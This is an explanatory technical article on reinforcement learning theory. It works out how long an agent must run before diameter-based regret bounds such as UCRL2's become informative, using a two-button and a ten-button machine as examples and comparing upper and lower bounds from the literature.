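# How long an agent must run before diameter-based regret bounds say anything

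## Regret, diameter and what makes a bound vacuous

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent acts, observes the result, receives a numerical reward and adjusts what it does next. It starts out ignorant of its environment, so it makes mistakes, and a regret bound is a proven limit on how much reward it can lose through them. A typical regret bound holds for a run of any length, but over a short run it is often useless, because it permits a loss larger than the agent could suffer by doing everything wrong. How long the agent must run before the bound becomes informative depends on the size of the environment and on how long the agent needs to recover from an error.

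### A machine with two buttons

The standard model of an environment is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has S states and A actions per state, and the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. By convention, rewards lie between 0 and 1.

A machine that can break is a very small example of an MDP, with S = 2 states and A = 2 actions. The operator receives a reward of 1 per step while the machine works and 0 while it is broken. The actions are two buttons. While the machine works, one button keeps it running and the other breaks it, but the operator does not know which is which. Once the machine is broken, a repair succeeds with probability 1/D on each step, whichever button the operator presses, so the repair takes D steps on average.

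A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state, and its average reward is the reward per step over an endless run. The policy of always pressing the harmless button has an average reward of 1. The policy of always pressing the harmful button has an average reward of 1/(D + 1), because an average of D broken steps follow each working one.

Regret measures how far an agent falls short of the best policy. The agent's lifetime, T, is the number of steps it acts in one deployment with no reset. Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, define regret as T times the best achievable average reward, minus the reward the agent collected in T steps. For the machine, the best average is 1, so regret is the number of steps it spent broken.

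The benchmark in that definition comes from an endless run, so even an operator who knows exactly what each button does can have positive expected regret over a finite one. If the machine is already broken when they start, their expected regret over a long lifetime is about D, because they can't skip the repair. Regret can also be negative. A gambling machine that pays 1 with probability 0.5 on each step has an average reward of 0.5, so a lucky player who collects 60 in 100 steps has a regret of −10.

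### Diameter, traps and bias span

Jaksch and colleagues introduced the diameter to measure how hard it is to get around in an MDP. For each ordered pair of states, there is a smallest average number of steps in which any policy can get from the first state to the second. The diameter is the largest of these numbers. In the machine, getting from working to broken takes one press and getting back takes D steps on average, so the diameter is D, which is why the repair probability was written as 1/D. The definition does not involve rewards. The diameter can be arbitrarily large, but Jaksch and colleagues show that it is at least log S − 3, with the logarithm taken to base A, so a very large environment cannot have a tiny diameter.

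An MDP with a finite diameter is communicating. Zurek and Chen (2026) note in *Bellman Residual Bracketing* that the diameter is finite whenever, for each pair of states, some policy has a positive probability of ever getting from one to the other. Even a repair that succeeds once in a billion steps is enough. Knowing that an MDP is communicating therefore tells us only that recovery is possible, and we need the value of D to know how long it takes.

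If the repair probability is zero, the broken state becomes a trap, which is a state or set of states with low reward that the agent can never leave. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) defines a trap as a state that, once reached, forces regret to grow in proportion to the lifetime. Kosoy's example is essentially the machine without repair. The agent earns 1 per step as long as it takes one action, and 0 forever after it takes the other.

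A trap must be both irreversible and harmful. *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (2023) gives the example of stirring cream into coffee, which cannot be undone but which the drinker may well want. Such a change is harmless if the new states are as rewarding as the old ones. A machine that is very slow to repair is not a trap either. It is a quasi-trap, a harmful but reversible mistake that resembles a trap on short timescales.

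The diameter ignores rewards, so it includes journeys that no sensible agent would want to make. The bias span takes rewards into account. It is the largest difference in total reward that an optimal agent gains by starting in one state rather than another. Suppose a broken machine takes D steps to repair, where D is the diameter, and the machine pays 1 per step when working and nothing when broken. An optimal agent that starts with the broken machine earns D less in total than one that starts with a working machine, so the bias span equals the diameter. If the broken machine still pays 0.9 per step, the agent loses only 0.1 per step, and the bias span drops to D/10 while the diameter stays at D.

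With rewards between 0 and 1, the bias span never exceeds the diameter D, because an agent in the worse state can reach the better one in at most D steps on average and then act as if it had started there. On average, it loses at most D steps of reward, each worth at most 1.

The diameter D can be infinite even when the bias span is finite. Bartlett and Tewari (2012), in *REGAL*, give a two-state example that amounts to an old machine with an optional upgrade. Suppose the old machine gives a reward of 0.9 per step and the new one gives 1. On each step the operator can attempt an upgrade, which succeeds with probability 0.01. No policy leads back from the new machine to the old, so the diameter is infinite. The bias span is the reward difference times the expected number of attempts, or 0.1 × 100 = 10. An infinite diameter is therefore poor evidence of a trap, and a bound that uses the bias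 span can be far smaller than one that uses D.

### Why the theorems assume recovery

An agent that doesn't know its environment has to experiment, and experiments can go wrong. In a multi-armed bandit, the simplest learning problem, the agent repeatedly chooses among slot machines and its choices don't affect its later options, so a bad pull loses reward only on that pull. In an MDP, a bad step may take the agent into a poor region from which it needs up to D steps to return, and it can lose a full unit of reward on each of those steps. For this reason, Jaksch and colleagues argue that any interesting regret bound seems to need a finite diameter.

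Regret is easy to compute for the two-button machine. Suppose D is 1,000 and the operator runs for ten million steps. The first press has a 50% chance of breaking the machine, which loses 1,000 steps of reward on average, so the expected regret is 500. After that, the operator knows which button is which and can avoid any further loss. A regret of 500 is negligible over ten million steps. Such regret is sublinear, meaning that the loss per step shrinks towards zero as the lifetime grows.

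In *Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Without Episodes*, Osband and Van Roy (2016) describe a problem they call "heaven and hell", in which a wrong first choice cannot be repaired. One of two actions leads to reward 1 forever, the other to reward 0 forever, and each is equally likely to be the good one. No algorithm can have an expected regret below T/2, half the maximum reward, because the agent learns which action was right only when it can no longer switch. Kosoy makes the same point with two environments that differ only in which button is harmful. Any algorithm's regret grows in proportion to T in at least one of them.

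So theorists have to assume the problem away. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) surveys the ways they do it. Some assume a communicating MDP. Others reset the agent to its starting state at regular intervals, so that no mistake has permanent effects. Others redefine regret to compare the agent only with the best it could still do from the state its past mistakes have put it in. Under that definition, an operator who has broken a machine beyond repair incurs no further regret, because no button is now better than any other. Plaut and colleagues object that this is the wrong standard for high-stakes uses, because a robotic vehicle cannot make up for a crash by driving well afterwards. Kosoy adds that algorithms built for sublinear regret in sufficiently general environments eventually enter every trap they encounter.

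Diameter-based bounds assume that the environment is communicating. This rules out infinite losses but allows any finite loss, however large. An environment where each attempt at repair has a one-in-a-billion chance of success still satisfies the assumption, but its diameter D is very large, which loosens the bound. The regret bound that Jaksch and colleagues prove for their algorithm UCRL2, for instance, grows in direct proportion to D.

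### When a bound is vacuous

The best average reward in an MDP is at most 1, and the reward an agent collects is at least 0, so regret after T steps can never exceed T. *Finite Constant Frontiers and Auditable Regret Certificates for Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb, 2026) states this ceiling explicitly. A theorem that limits regret to T or more therefore excludes nothing. Suppose an operator will run the machine for 10,000 steps and a theorem guarantees a regret of at most 50,000. That guarantee holds even if the operator breaks the machine on the first step and again after every repair.

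Such a bound is vacuous because it is no smaller than a limit on regret that even the worst agent cannot exceed. The term is common in learning theory. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) illustrates it with a bound of more than 100% error on a classification task. In reinforcement learning the limit is usually T, but it can be lower. If the broken machine still pays 0.9, no operator can lose more than T/10, so a bound of T/5 is vacuous.

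This test is easy to pass. A stricter one compares the bound with the regret of a random or default policy. If D is again 1,000 and the factory has a standing routine that accidentally hits the harmful button once in 4,000 working steps, the machine works for 4,000 of every 5,000 steps on average, and the routine's regret is about 0.2T. A learning algorithm with a guaranteed regret of at most T/2 has a non-vacuous guarantee, but the guarantee would have to be below 0.2T to give the factory a reason to switch.

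Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) use a stricter test of this sort in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, counting a bound as vacuous if it is no better than random guessing. For predicting the next token from a vocabulary of V tokens, random guessing has an error rate of 1 − 1/V. With 50,000 tokens that is 99.998%, so the two tests nearly coincide. For the factory they differ by a factor of five. The choice of comparison matters a lot here. An operator who presses buttons at random keeps the same machine running only about 0.2% of the time, so beating that operator proves very little. It makes more sense to compare the agent with whatever it would replace.

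### Weak proofs, weak agents and hard problems

A vacuous bound is a limitation of a proof. It doesn't imply that the agent performs badly, which depends on the particular agent and environment. It also doesn't imply that no agent could perform well, which is a claim about the problem itself and needs its own proof.

Agents often do well in environments where the bounds are too large to be useful. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, ran two widely used algorithms, PPO and DQN, on 155 deterministic environments drawn from Atari games and other benchmarks. At least one of the two found an optimal policy in 119 of them. They compared the training steps each algorithm needed with several theoretical bounds. Where PPO succeeded, the worst-case bound was off by a median factor of about 7 × 10¹⁰. For the first 50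 steps of the Atari game Freeway, the worst-case bound was around 10²⁵ training steps, but both algorithms needed fewer than 1.5 million. These bounds count training steps in short, repeated episodes, so the numbers do not carry over to regret in a single lifetime. The reasoning does carry over, because a worst-case bound has to cover the hardest environment that fits its assumptions, and the environment at hand is usually easier.

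A smaller bound is also not necessarily more informative. Another bound in the same comparison missed PPO's actual training time by a median factor of only 20, but its rank correlation with that training time was just 0.26, so it was a poor guide to which environments were hard.

Showing that no agent could do well requires a lower bound that holds for every algorithm. Zamir, Zurek and Chen (2026) prove one in *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs*: for any algorithm, there is an MDP of diameter at most D in which its expected regret is at least T/4 whenever the lifetime T is at most DSA/32. The bad MDP depends on the algorithm, so the theorem rules out only an algorithm that does well on all such MDPs. An operator who happens to favour the harmless button will have zero regret on the machine as it stands, but will do terribly on an identical machine with the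 buttons swapped.

Even full knowledge sometimes doesn't reduce regret. If D is 1,000 and the operator starts with a broken machine and has 100 steps left, the expected regret is about 95 out of a possible 100, whether the operator is an expert or a novice.

If every algorithm must lose at least T/4 somewhere in a class of environments, then no valid bound on expected regret for the whole class can be smaller than T/4. But a vacuous bound doesn't show that high regret is unavoidable, because the proof may just be loose. Nor does a non-vacuous bound show that an agent performs well. A guarantee of at most 0.9T is technically informative, but an agent can satisfy it while losing nine-tenths of the available reward.

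## Turning a regret bound into a minimum running time

Most regret bounds grow with the square root of the lifetime T, so a bound that is vacuous for a short lifetime drops below T for a long enough one. The bound's threshold time is the lifetime at which this happens.

The bound can be written as C√T, where C collects everything that depends on the environment. It equals T when √T = C, so the threshold time is C². An operator who wants a stronger guarantee, such as an average loss of at most ε of reward per step, can set C√T equal to εT, which gives T = C²/ε². The threshold time is the case ε = 1.

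### Two rates and a rule of thumb

Theorists usually quote only the rate of a bound, which leaves out constants and logarithms. Two rates matter most here:

- A rate of √(DSAT) gives T ≥ DSA/ε².
- A rate of D√(SAT) gives T ≥ D²SA/ε².

With ε = 1, the second of these gives the rule of thumb that the lifetime must exceed the diameter squared times the number of states times the number of actions.

Intuitively, we might hope for a threshold of DSA steps. In a multi-armed bandit with B arms, the standard regret bound grows as √(BT), so its threshold is about B pulls, enough to try each arm once. An MDP has SA state-action pairs, and the agent may need D steps to reach the next pair it wants to try. Jaksch and colleagues use this comparison to argue that √(DSAT) is the natural rate for MDPs, and they prove that no algorithm can beat it in general.

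Suppose a machine has S = 10 conditions and A = 10 buttons, and the operator presses one button per second. The operator can get from any condition to any other in at most D = 100 seconds on average. DSA is then 10,000 steps, or just under three hours. D²SA is a million steps, or about 12 days. Both running times would be acceptable for a machine that will run for years.

Because the threshold is the square of C, a proof that is loose by a factor of 10 makes the threshold 100 times longer. Dividing ε by 10 has the same effect, so if the operator wants to lose at most 0.1 per step, the 12 days become just over three years.

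The range of the rewards can matter too. If every reward is between 0.9 and 1, regret cannot exceed T/10, and a bound takes 100 times as long to fall below that ceiling. An operator who knows the range in advance can avoid this delay. Jaksch and colleagues note that their bounds scale with the width of the reward range, so a known width of 0.1 shrinks the bound by the same factor as the ceiling, and the minimum running time does not change.

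### How UCRL2 works

A regret rate omits the constants, so it doesn't guarantee any particular regret after a given number of steps. To calculate a minimum running time, we need a theorem that states the constants, and the classic example is the bound Jaksch and colleagues prove for UCRL2.

UCRL2 follows a principle known as optimism in the face of uncertainty. It works out which MDPs are compatible with its experience and acts as if it were in the best of them. If that guess is right, it earns a high reward. If the guess is wrong, it collects data that help to rule the guess out. The algorithm knows S and A but not D, and the operator chooses δ, the probability with which the guarantee may fail. It then repeats four steps:

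1. For each pair of a state and an action, it counts the visits so far, N, and estimates the average reward and the probability of each next state.
2. It puts an error margin around each estimate. At step t, the margin for the reward is √(7 log(2SAt/δ)/(2N)). The margin for the next-state probabilities, with the errors added up over all next states, is √(14S log(2At/δ)/N). Every MDP within these margins counts as plausible.
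3. It searches the plausible MDPs for the one that allows the highest average reward, and adopts the best policy for it.
4. It follows that policy until it has visited some pair as often in the current round as in all earlier rounds combined. Then it starts again at step 1.

UCRL2 rarely changes its policy because it waits for a count to double first. The number of rounds is at most SA log₂(8T/SA), so on the ten-button machine UCRL2 changes its policy no more than about 3,500 times in 300 billion steps.

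The margins are very wide at first. The absolute differences between two probability distributions add up to at most 2 over all outcomes, so a margin of 2 or more excludes nothing. With δ = 0.05, the margin for a pair on the ten-button machine falls below 2 only after about 600 visits. If UCRL2 visits all 100 pairs equally often, that takes 60,000 steps, or 17 hours, compared with the three hours suggested by DSA. Until then, UCRL2 treats it as possible that every button leads straight to the best condition.

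### Where the diameter enters the proof

The optimistic MDP is at least as good as the real one, apart from a small computational error. UCRL2's regret is therefore at most the gap between the reward the optimistic MDP predicts and the reward UCRL2 receives. Most of this gap arises because the optimistic MDP's transition probabilities lead to good states more often than the real ones do.

The reward lost to such an error depends on how much better the good states are than the bad ones. Jaksch and colleagues show that the values the algorithm assigns to any two states differ by at most D, for the same reason that the bias span never exceeds D. So if UCRL2 overestimates its chance of landing in the best state rather than the worst by one percentage point, it can lose up to 0.01 × D per step. With D = 100, that is 1, the whole reward for the step.

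Adding up the regret from each visit to a state-action pair roughly explains the rate. After N visits to a pair, the margin is about √(S/N), ignoring constants and logarithms, so the next visit adds at most about D√(S/N) to the regret. The sum over N visits is about 2D√(SN). If T steps fall evenly on SA pairs, each pair gets T/(SA) visits, and the total is about 2DS√(AT). One factor of √S arises because each pair has S next-state probabilities to estimate, and the other because there are SA pairs.

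Two more terms in the bound depend on the diameter D. The agent can by chance land in bad states more often than the true probabilities imply, which adds regret on the order of D√T. Each change of policy can add up to D more. On the ten-button machine, these two terms increase the bound by less than 1%.

The final theorem is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, UCRL2's regret is at most 34·DS√(AT log(T/δ)) for every lifetime T > 1.

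### Eleven thousand years for a ten-button machine

Setting this bound equal to T and squaring gives T = 34²·D²S²A·log(T/δ). For the ten-button machine, that is T = 1.156 × 10¹⁰ × log(T/0.05), with the natural logarithm. T appears on both sides, but the logarithm changes slowly, so we can start with a guess and repeat the calculation. A guess of 10¹¹ gives 3.3 × 10¹¹, and after further rounds the result settles at 3.4 × 10¹¹. At one step per second, this is about 11,000 years.

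The rule of thumb gave 12 days. The proved threshold is about 340,000 times longer, and the ratio has three factors:

- The constant 34 contributes 34² = 1,156.
- The extra factor of S contributes 10.
- The logarithm contributes about 30.

So most of the gap comes from the constant, at least for this machine. The extra S would matter much more in a larger environment. With 1,000 states, it would contribute a factor of 1,000, almost as much as the constant.

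Much of the constant comes from rounding. Late in the proof, Jaksch and colleagues double the main term to absorb a much smaller one, then simplify the expression to get 34. Solving for T before that simplification gives a threshold of about 10¹¹ steps, or 3,300 years. Undoing the doubling as well lowers it to about 2.5 × 10¹⁰ steps, or 800 years. The constant was rounded up for a theorem about rates, where a short running time was not the goal, so it would be unfair to treat 11,000 years as the best this proof can do, though even 800 years is far too long to be practical for a machine with ten buttons.

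Stronger guarantees take even longer. Jaksch and colleagues' Corollary 3 states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the average regret per step is at most ε for any

T ≥ 4·34²·(D²S²A/ε²)·log(34DSA/(δε)).

With ε = 0.1, this is 8.3 × 10¹³ steps, or 2.6 million years. The corollary is convenient because T no longer appears on both sides, but it roughly doubles the running time. Solving the original bound directly gives 4.0 × 10¹³ steps, or 1.3 million years. The table below uses the direct solution.

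| Bound | Steps until it falls below T | Steps until it falls below 0.1T |
|---|---|---|
| √(DSAT), no constants or logarithms | 10⁴ (3 hours) | 10⁶ (12 days) |
| D√(SAT), no constants or logarithms | 10⁶ (12 days) | 10⁸ (3 years) |
| DS√(AT), no constants or logarithms | 10⁷ (4 months) | 10⁹ (32 years) |
| UCRL2's full bound, δ = 0.05 | 3.4 × 10¹¹ (11,000 years) | 4.0 × 10¹³ (1.3 million years) |

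Requiring more confidence adds relatively little running time, because the failure probability δ appears only inside the logarithm. Lowering δ from one in 20 to one in a million raises the minimum running time from 11,000 years to about 15,000.

Jaksch and colleagues also prove that UCRL2's expected regret grows at most logarithmically in T, which over a long run is much slower than √T. The leading term of this bound is 34²·D²S²A·log(T)/g, where g is the difference in average reward between the best and second-best policies. Since g is at most 1, the bound cannot fall below T before about 3 × 10¹¹ steps either. It helps an operator who wants a small average loss ε, but only if g is larger than ε, meaning that the second-best policy loses more than the operator would tolerate.

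### A faster rate that failed

UCRL2's rate of DS√(AT) is √S times larger than the D√(SAT) behind the rule of thumb. In *Optimistic posterior sampling for reinforcement learning* (2017), Shipra Agrawal and Randy Jia announced an algorithm with a rate of D√(SAT) once T is at least S⁵A. For the ten-button machine, S⁵A and D²SA both happen to be a million steps.

The algorithm uses posterior sampling instead of searching for the best plausible MDP. For each state-action pair, it draws several random samples of the transition probabilities, with values that are likelier given the data coming up more often. It then plans with the most favourable samples.

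The improvement in the rate depended on a lemma about estimation errors. Suppose we estimate the probabilities of S next states from n visits and use them to predict the value of the next state. If the values of the states are fixed in advance, the prediction error doesn't depend on S, because overestimates and underestimates partly cancel out. A learning algorithm can't rely on this, because it computes the values from the same data, so they may be highest for the states whose probabilities it overestimates. According to Agrawal and Jia's lemma, the error doesn't depend on S even for the worst choice of values between 0 and D.

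The lemma is false. Zhang and Ji (2019), in *Regret Minimization for Reinforcement Learning by Evaluating the Optimal Bias Function*, gave a counterexample that amounts to rolling a die with a huge number of sides. If we roll a million-sided die 100 times, each side that comes up gets an estimated probability of about 1%, when the truth is 0.0001%, and the other sides get zero. The estimate differs from the truth by almost 2, the largest difference possible. With D = 2, the lemma would bound the difference by 0.61 with 99% probability.

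The lemma fails even when data are plentiful, not just in the extreme case of a die with far more sides than rolls. Qian, Fruit and colleagues (2020) showed this in *Concentration Inequalities for Multinoulli Random Variables* by fixing the number of sides and letting the number of rolls grow without limit. The error shrinks but remains proportional to √S. They also pointed out that the error for the worst choice of values is exactly D/2 times the summed difference in probabilities. UCRL2 already uses this quantity, so the lemma could not have avoided the √S.

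Agrawal and Jia corrected their rate to DS√(AT) in the journal version, *Optimistic Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), and describe it as "of the same order as that of UCRL2". They now argue for the algorithm on practical grounds, because it can use any standard method for solving MDPs, whereas UCRL2 needs a special one. For the ten-button machine, the correction makes the minimum running time ten times longer, ignoring constants and logarithms.

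### Which algorithms reach the better rates

The rule of thumb still holds, because other researchers have proved the stronger rate √(DSAT), and any algorithm with that rate also satisfies D√(SAT). Their bound removes factors of √D and √S from UCRL2's.

The first improvement removed the extra factor of √D. The proof for UCRL2 uses a bound in which the value of the next state can vary by the full D at every step, but swings that large are rare. For example, if a repair fixes a broken machine with probability 1/D per step, success raises the value of the agent's position by about D, so the variance per step is about D² × 1/D = D, rather than D². Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric (2020), in *Improved Analysis of UCRL2 with Empirical Bernstein Inequality*, used variance-based error margins to prove a rate of √(DΓSAT) for a variant called UCRL2B, with an extra term that matters in short lifetimes. Γ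 is the largest number of next states that any single action can lead to. UCRL2B is already close to the best rate if every action has only two possible outcomes (Γ = 2), but the extra √S remains if an action can lead to any state (Γ = S).

*Tightening Exploration in Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning* (2020) refines this approach with an algorithm called UCRL3. Its bound replaces the single diameter with a local diameter for each state, so slow recovery in one part of the environment need not inflate every state's contribution to the bound. In the worst case, the bound's rate is similar to UCRL2B's.

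Zhang and Ji removed the √S as well. That factor arises because the state values could be almost anything, so their algorithm, EBF, narrows them down. The reward the agent collects while travelling from one state to another is evidence of how much the two states differ in value. With enough of this evidence, the values are nearly fixed, and the errors cancel out as if the values had been known from the start. EBF achieves a regret bound of √(DSAT) without knowing D, but it has to solve an optimisation problem that has no known efficient method.

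Boone and Zhang (2024), in *Achieving Tractable Minimax Optimal Regret in Average Reward MDPs*, turned the same idea into an algorithm, PMEVI-DT, that runs in reasonable time. Its regret rate is √(HSAT), where H is the bias span. H is never more than D, so this implies √(DSAT). Zamir and colleagues reach the same rate with a simpler algorithm, FOCUS, whose bound has much smaller extra terms.

Tossou, Basu and Dimitrakakis (2019) claimed the √(DSAT) rate earlier, in *Near-optimal Optimistic Reinforcement Learning using Empirical Bernstein Inequalities*, for UCRL-V, an efficient algorithm that needs no knowledge of D. If their proof is right, they solved the problem five years before Boone and Zhang. Yet Boone and Zhang describe EBF as the only earlier method with the optimal rate, and neither their comparison of algorithms nor the one by Zamir and colleagues lists UCRL-V. Agrawal and Jia also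 credit Zhang and Ji with the best result. It seems safer not to rely on UCRL-V alone.

| Algorithm | Source | Rate | Efficient to run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCRL2 | Jaksch and colleagues | DS√(AT) | Yes |
| Optimistic posterior sampling | Agrawal and Jia, corrected | DS√(AT) | Yes |
| UCRL2B | Fruit and colleagues | √(DΓSAT) | Yes |
| EBF | Zhang and Ji | √(DSAT) | No |
| UCRL-V | Tossou and colleagues | √(DSAT), as stated | Yes |
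| PMEVI-DT | Boone and Zhang | √(HSAT) | Yes |
| FOCUS | Zamir and colleagues | √(HSAT) | Yes |

### Better rates, similar waits

The constants in the two bounds differ, but if they were the same, going from DS√(AT) to √(DSAT) would shorten the threshold by a factor of D × S. That factor is 1,000 for the ten-button machine, so the 11,000 years would become 11.

Zhang and Ji prove a regret of at most 491·√(SADT log(S³A²T log(T)/δ)) for EBF. For the ten-button machine, this bound falls below T at about 10¹¹ steps, or 3,300 years. That is a threefold improvement over UCRL2's published bound, not a 1,000-fold one, and no improvement over the same UCRL2 bound before its last simplification. The theorem doesn't strictly cover this machine, because it requires S, A and D to be at least 20 and T to exceed a polynomial that Zhang and Ji leave unspecified.

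UCRL-V's stated bound falls below T only after about 2.3 × 10¹³ steps, or 730,000 years. That is nearly 70 times as long as for UCRL2, even though UCRL-V has the better rate, because its bound has a leading constant of 2¹⁰ and more logarithms. Going by the two formulas, UCRL-V has the lower threshold only when D × S is above roughly 100,000.

Boone and Zhang, for PMEVI-DT, and Zamir and colleagues, for FOCUS, give their rates only up to a constant factor, so we can't calculate a minimum running time in years for either algorithm.

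## How soon any learner could do well

The running times calculated so far come from proofs, and a better proof could shorten them. But some of the wait is unavoidable, because an agent needs time to discover which actions help before it can benefit from them. Lower bounds measure this part because they hold for every algorithm.

### Searching for one good button

Suppose a button has an effect once in D presses on average. With D = 100, ten presses produce no effect 90% of the time, and even 100 presses produce none 37% of the time. An operator therefore needs about D presses to find out whether the button does anything. If any of the SA state-action pairs could be the useful one, checking them all takes about DSA steps, or just under three hours for the ten-button machine.

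Zamir and colleagues made this intuition precise by proving that every algorithm has an expected regret of at least T/4 in some MDP of diameter at most D, for all lifetimes T up to DSA/32. Their theorem requires S ≥ 2, A ≥ 2 and D ≥ 4⌈log_A S⌉. For the ten-button machine, it covers the first 312 steps, or about five minutes.

The environment in the proof is a tree-shaped maze. At the root and every branching point, buttons lead to different states one level down, and any spare buttons do nothing. At the end of each branch, one button leads back to the root and the others do nothing, except that one button at one branch end has a probability of 2/D per press of moving the operator to a good state. The good state gives a reward of 1 per step for as long as the operator stays there, and every other state gives 0.

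With ten states and ten buttons, the maze has a root, eight branch ends and the good state. Each branch end has nine candidate buttons, so there are 72 candidates, and the right one works on 2% of presses. An operator who knows which one it is needs about 50 presses plus a step or two of walking, so the diameter is well under 100. For an operator who doesn't know, the proof runs as follows:

1. Until the operator reaches the good state, every candidate press has failed. This looks the same whichever candidate is right, so the operator has no clue where to search.
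2. In DSA/32 steps, the operator cannot try every candidate often. At least one of them gets D/8 presses or fewer on average. Suppose that this is the right one.
3. A count that averages D/8 reaches D/4 at most half the time. So with probability at least 1/2, the operator presses the right button fewer than D/4 times.
4. Each press works with probability 2/D, so the chance that all of these presses fail is at least 1/2.

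So with probability at least 1/4, the operator never reaches the good state and loses all T steps of reward. The same result holds in this maze for every shorter lifetime, because a button that the operator neglects over five minutes gets no more presses in the first two.

Each step of the proof loosens the bound considerably, but this maze is small enough that we can calculate the loss directly. Suppose the operator knows the whole layout except which button is right. The best plan is to try all 72 candidates equally often. Averaged over the 72 possible mazes, the operator still loses at least 299 of the first 312 steps, or 96%. An expert who knows the right button loses about 51 steps, or 16%. Most of the operator's loss therefore comes from not knowing the right button rather than from the button's slowness.

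The novice's unavoidable loss grows to about 3,350 steps over a lifetime of 10,000, a third of the total, and then levels off at about 3,560. After a few days of running, it is a negligible share of the total.

Nothing in the maze can break, but the operator starts in a poor place and takes a long time to find the way out, which is why the diameter matters. A large D can therefore make learning slow even where no action does any damage.

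### Telling similar buttons apart

Once a lifetime is much longer than DSA, the operator has had time to try everything, and the main difficulty becomes telling the best button from others that are almost as good.

Jaksch and colleagues proved that for any algorithm, there is an MDP with S states, A actions and diameter D in which the expected regret after T steps is at least 0.015·√(DSAT), whatever the starting state. The result holds when S and A are at least 10, D is at least 20 log_A S, and T is at least DSA.

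Their environment consists of blocks of two states, one with reward 0 and one with reward 1. In the state with reward 0, each candidate action leads to the other state with probability 4/D, except for one action in one block, which has a slightly higher probability. In the state with reward 1, every candidate action leads back with probability 4/D, so the agent spends about half its time in each state. Further actions connect the blocks into a tree so that the agent can travel between them.

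For the ten-button machine and a lifetime of 10,000 steps, there are five blocks with four candidates each. Ordinary buttons work on 4.00% of presses and the special one on 4.18%, which raises the best average reward from 0.5 to 0.511. Jaksch and colleagues make the special button's advantage smaller for longer lifetimes, in proportion to 1/√T, so that it stays just too small to detect reliably in the time available. If the lifetime is four times as long, the loss per step halves and the total loss doubles, which is why the bound grows with √T.

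The theorem's constant, 0.015, is larger than the proof supports. The same factor appears in the last line of the proof, but there it multiplies √(D′kA′T), where D′ = D/4, k is the number of blocks and A′ is the number of candidates in each. That square root is only about a quarter of √(DSAT). For the ten-button machine over 10,000 steps, the theorem gives a lower bound of 150 on regret, but in the environment from the proof, an operator who never finds the special button has a regret of only about 116. The rate still holds, but the constant needs a different argument.

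Shihab and colleagues supply one. They also join two-state blocks into a tree, but they use only three buttons in each block for travel (to the parent block and two child blocks), which leaves A − 3 candidates in each block. Ordinary buttons work with a probability of about 2/D instead of 4/D. The ten-button machine then has 35 candidates instead of 20, each working on about 2.1% of presses, so the special button is harder to find. Their general theorem gives a regret of at least about 157 over 10,000 steps for this machine, so the figure of 150 holds after all.

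They also derive simpler bounds of the form c·√(DSAT), where the constant c depends on the size of the environment. In the table, L is the longest path between two blocks of the tree, and S must be even.

| Constant c | States | Actions | Diameter | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0152 | at least 24 | at least 5 | at least 64(L + 1) | at least 100·DSA |
| 0.0200 | at least 40 | at least 10 | at least 8(L + 1) | at least 25·DSA |
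| 0.0239 | at least 24 | at least 50 | at least 8(L + 1) | at least 25·DSA |
| 0.0291 | at least 100 | at least 100 | at least 64(L + 1) | at least 100·DSA |

The smallest machine that meets the conditions for the highest constant has 100 states, 100 buttons and a diameter of 704. It must run for at least 704 million steps, or 22 years at one step per second. This method can't raise the constant much further, because even under ideal conditions the constant only approaches 1/32, or about 0.031.

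For the ten-button machine, the general theorem implies that no algorithm can guarantee an average loss below 0.1% of reward per step until it has run for about five million steps, or nearly two months.

Shihab and colleagues checked their theorem by running a learning algorithm on every environment in the family, for three sets of parameters. The theorem's lower bound was between 0.32% and 2.2% of the regret they observed. The bound may be far too low, or the algorithm may have been far from the best possible, and we can't tell which from this experiment.

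### States that no policy can reach

So far D has been finite. It becomes infinite if the list of states includes even one that the agent can never enter, and such lists are common. Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric (2018), in *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes*, give the example of the video game Breakout, in which a ball knocks bricks out of a wall. The screen could show a wall with a single hole in its middle, but no sequence of moves starting from a full wall produces that picture. A designer who lists all possible pictures as states unintentionally makes the diameter infinite.

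This is harmless for a human player, but it makes UCRL2's regret grow in proportion to T. UCRL2 assumes that a state it has never visited pays the maximum reward and that every button has some small chance of leading there. More data shrink that chance but never to zero. UCRL2 plans for an endless run, in which even a tiny chance of reaching a permanent maximum reward is worth pursuing, so it keeps searching for the state. Jaksch and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest treating every transition not yet observed as impossible and adding extra exploration between rounds. This adds a large constant to the regret.

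Fruit and colleagues' algorithm, TUCRL, has a more careful rule for when to stop searching for unvisited states. At step t, if it has tried a state-action pair more than about √(t/(SA)) times without reaching an unvisited state, it assumes that the pair cannot lead to one. On the ten-button machine, the limit is 100 tries after a million steps and 200 after four million. Because the limit rises, TUCRL can later reconsider a pair it had ruled out. This matters because a state that seems unreachable may only be very hard to reach.

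The rule limits these searches, so that over T steps TUCRL tries pairs below the limit at most about 2√(SAT) times, plus a constant. Its overall regret has the same √T term as a variance-based version of UCRL2, but with the diameter and number of states calculated only over the part of the environment that the agent can reach, which is where it must start. The drawback is a long early period, about D²S³A steps, in which regret may grow in proportion to T. Ignoring constants and logarithms, this period lasts 10⁸ steps, or three years, for the ten-button machine, compared with at most four months for UCRL2 when every state is reachable.

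Fruit and colleagues tested TUCRL on a standard taxi problem, in which a taxi picks up a passenger and drives to a destination. The usual description has 500 states, 100 of which are unreachable. With all 500 states included, UCRL2's regret grew linearly, while TUCRL learned to perform well. When they removed the unreachable states, the two algorithms did about equally well, with UCRL2 slightly ahead. A third algorithm, SCAL, beat TUCRL, but it was given an upper bound on the bias span.

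These runs illustrate the mechanism but give weaker support for the theorem. For the taxi, Fruit and colleagues shrank the error margins to 1% of their theoretical size, so the proved guarantees do not cover the algorithms they ran. That they needed such a large cut also suggests that the theoretical margins are very cautious.

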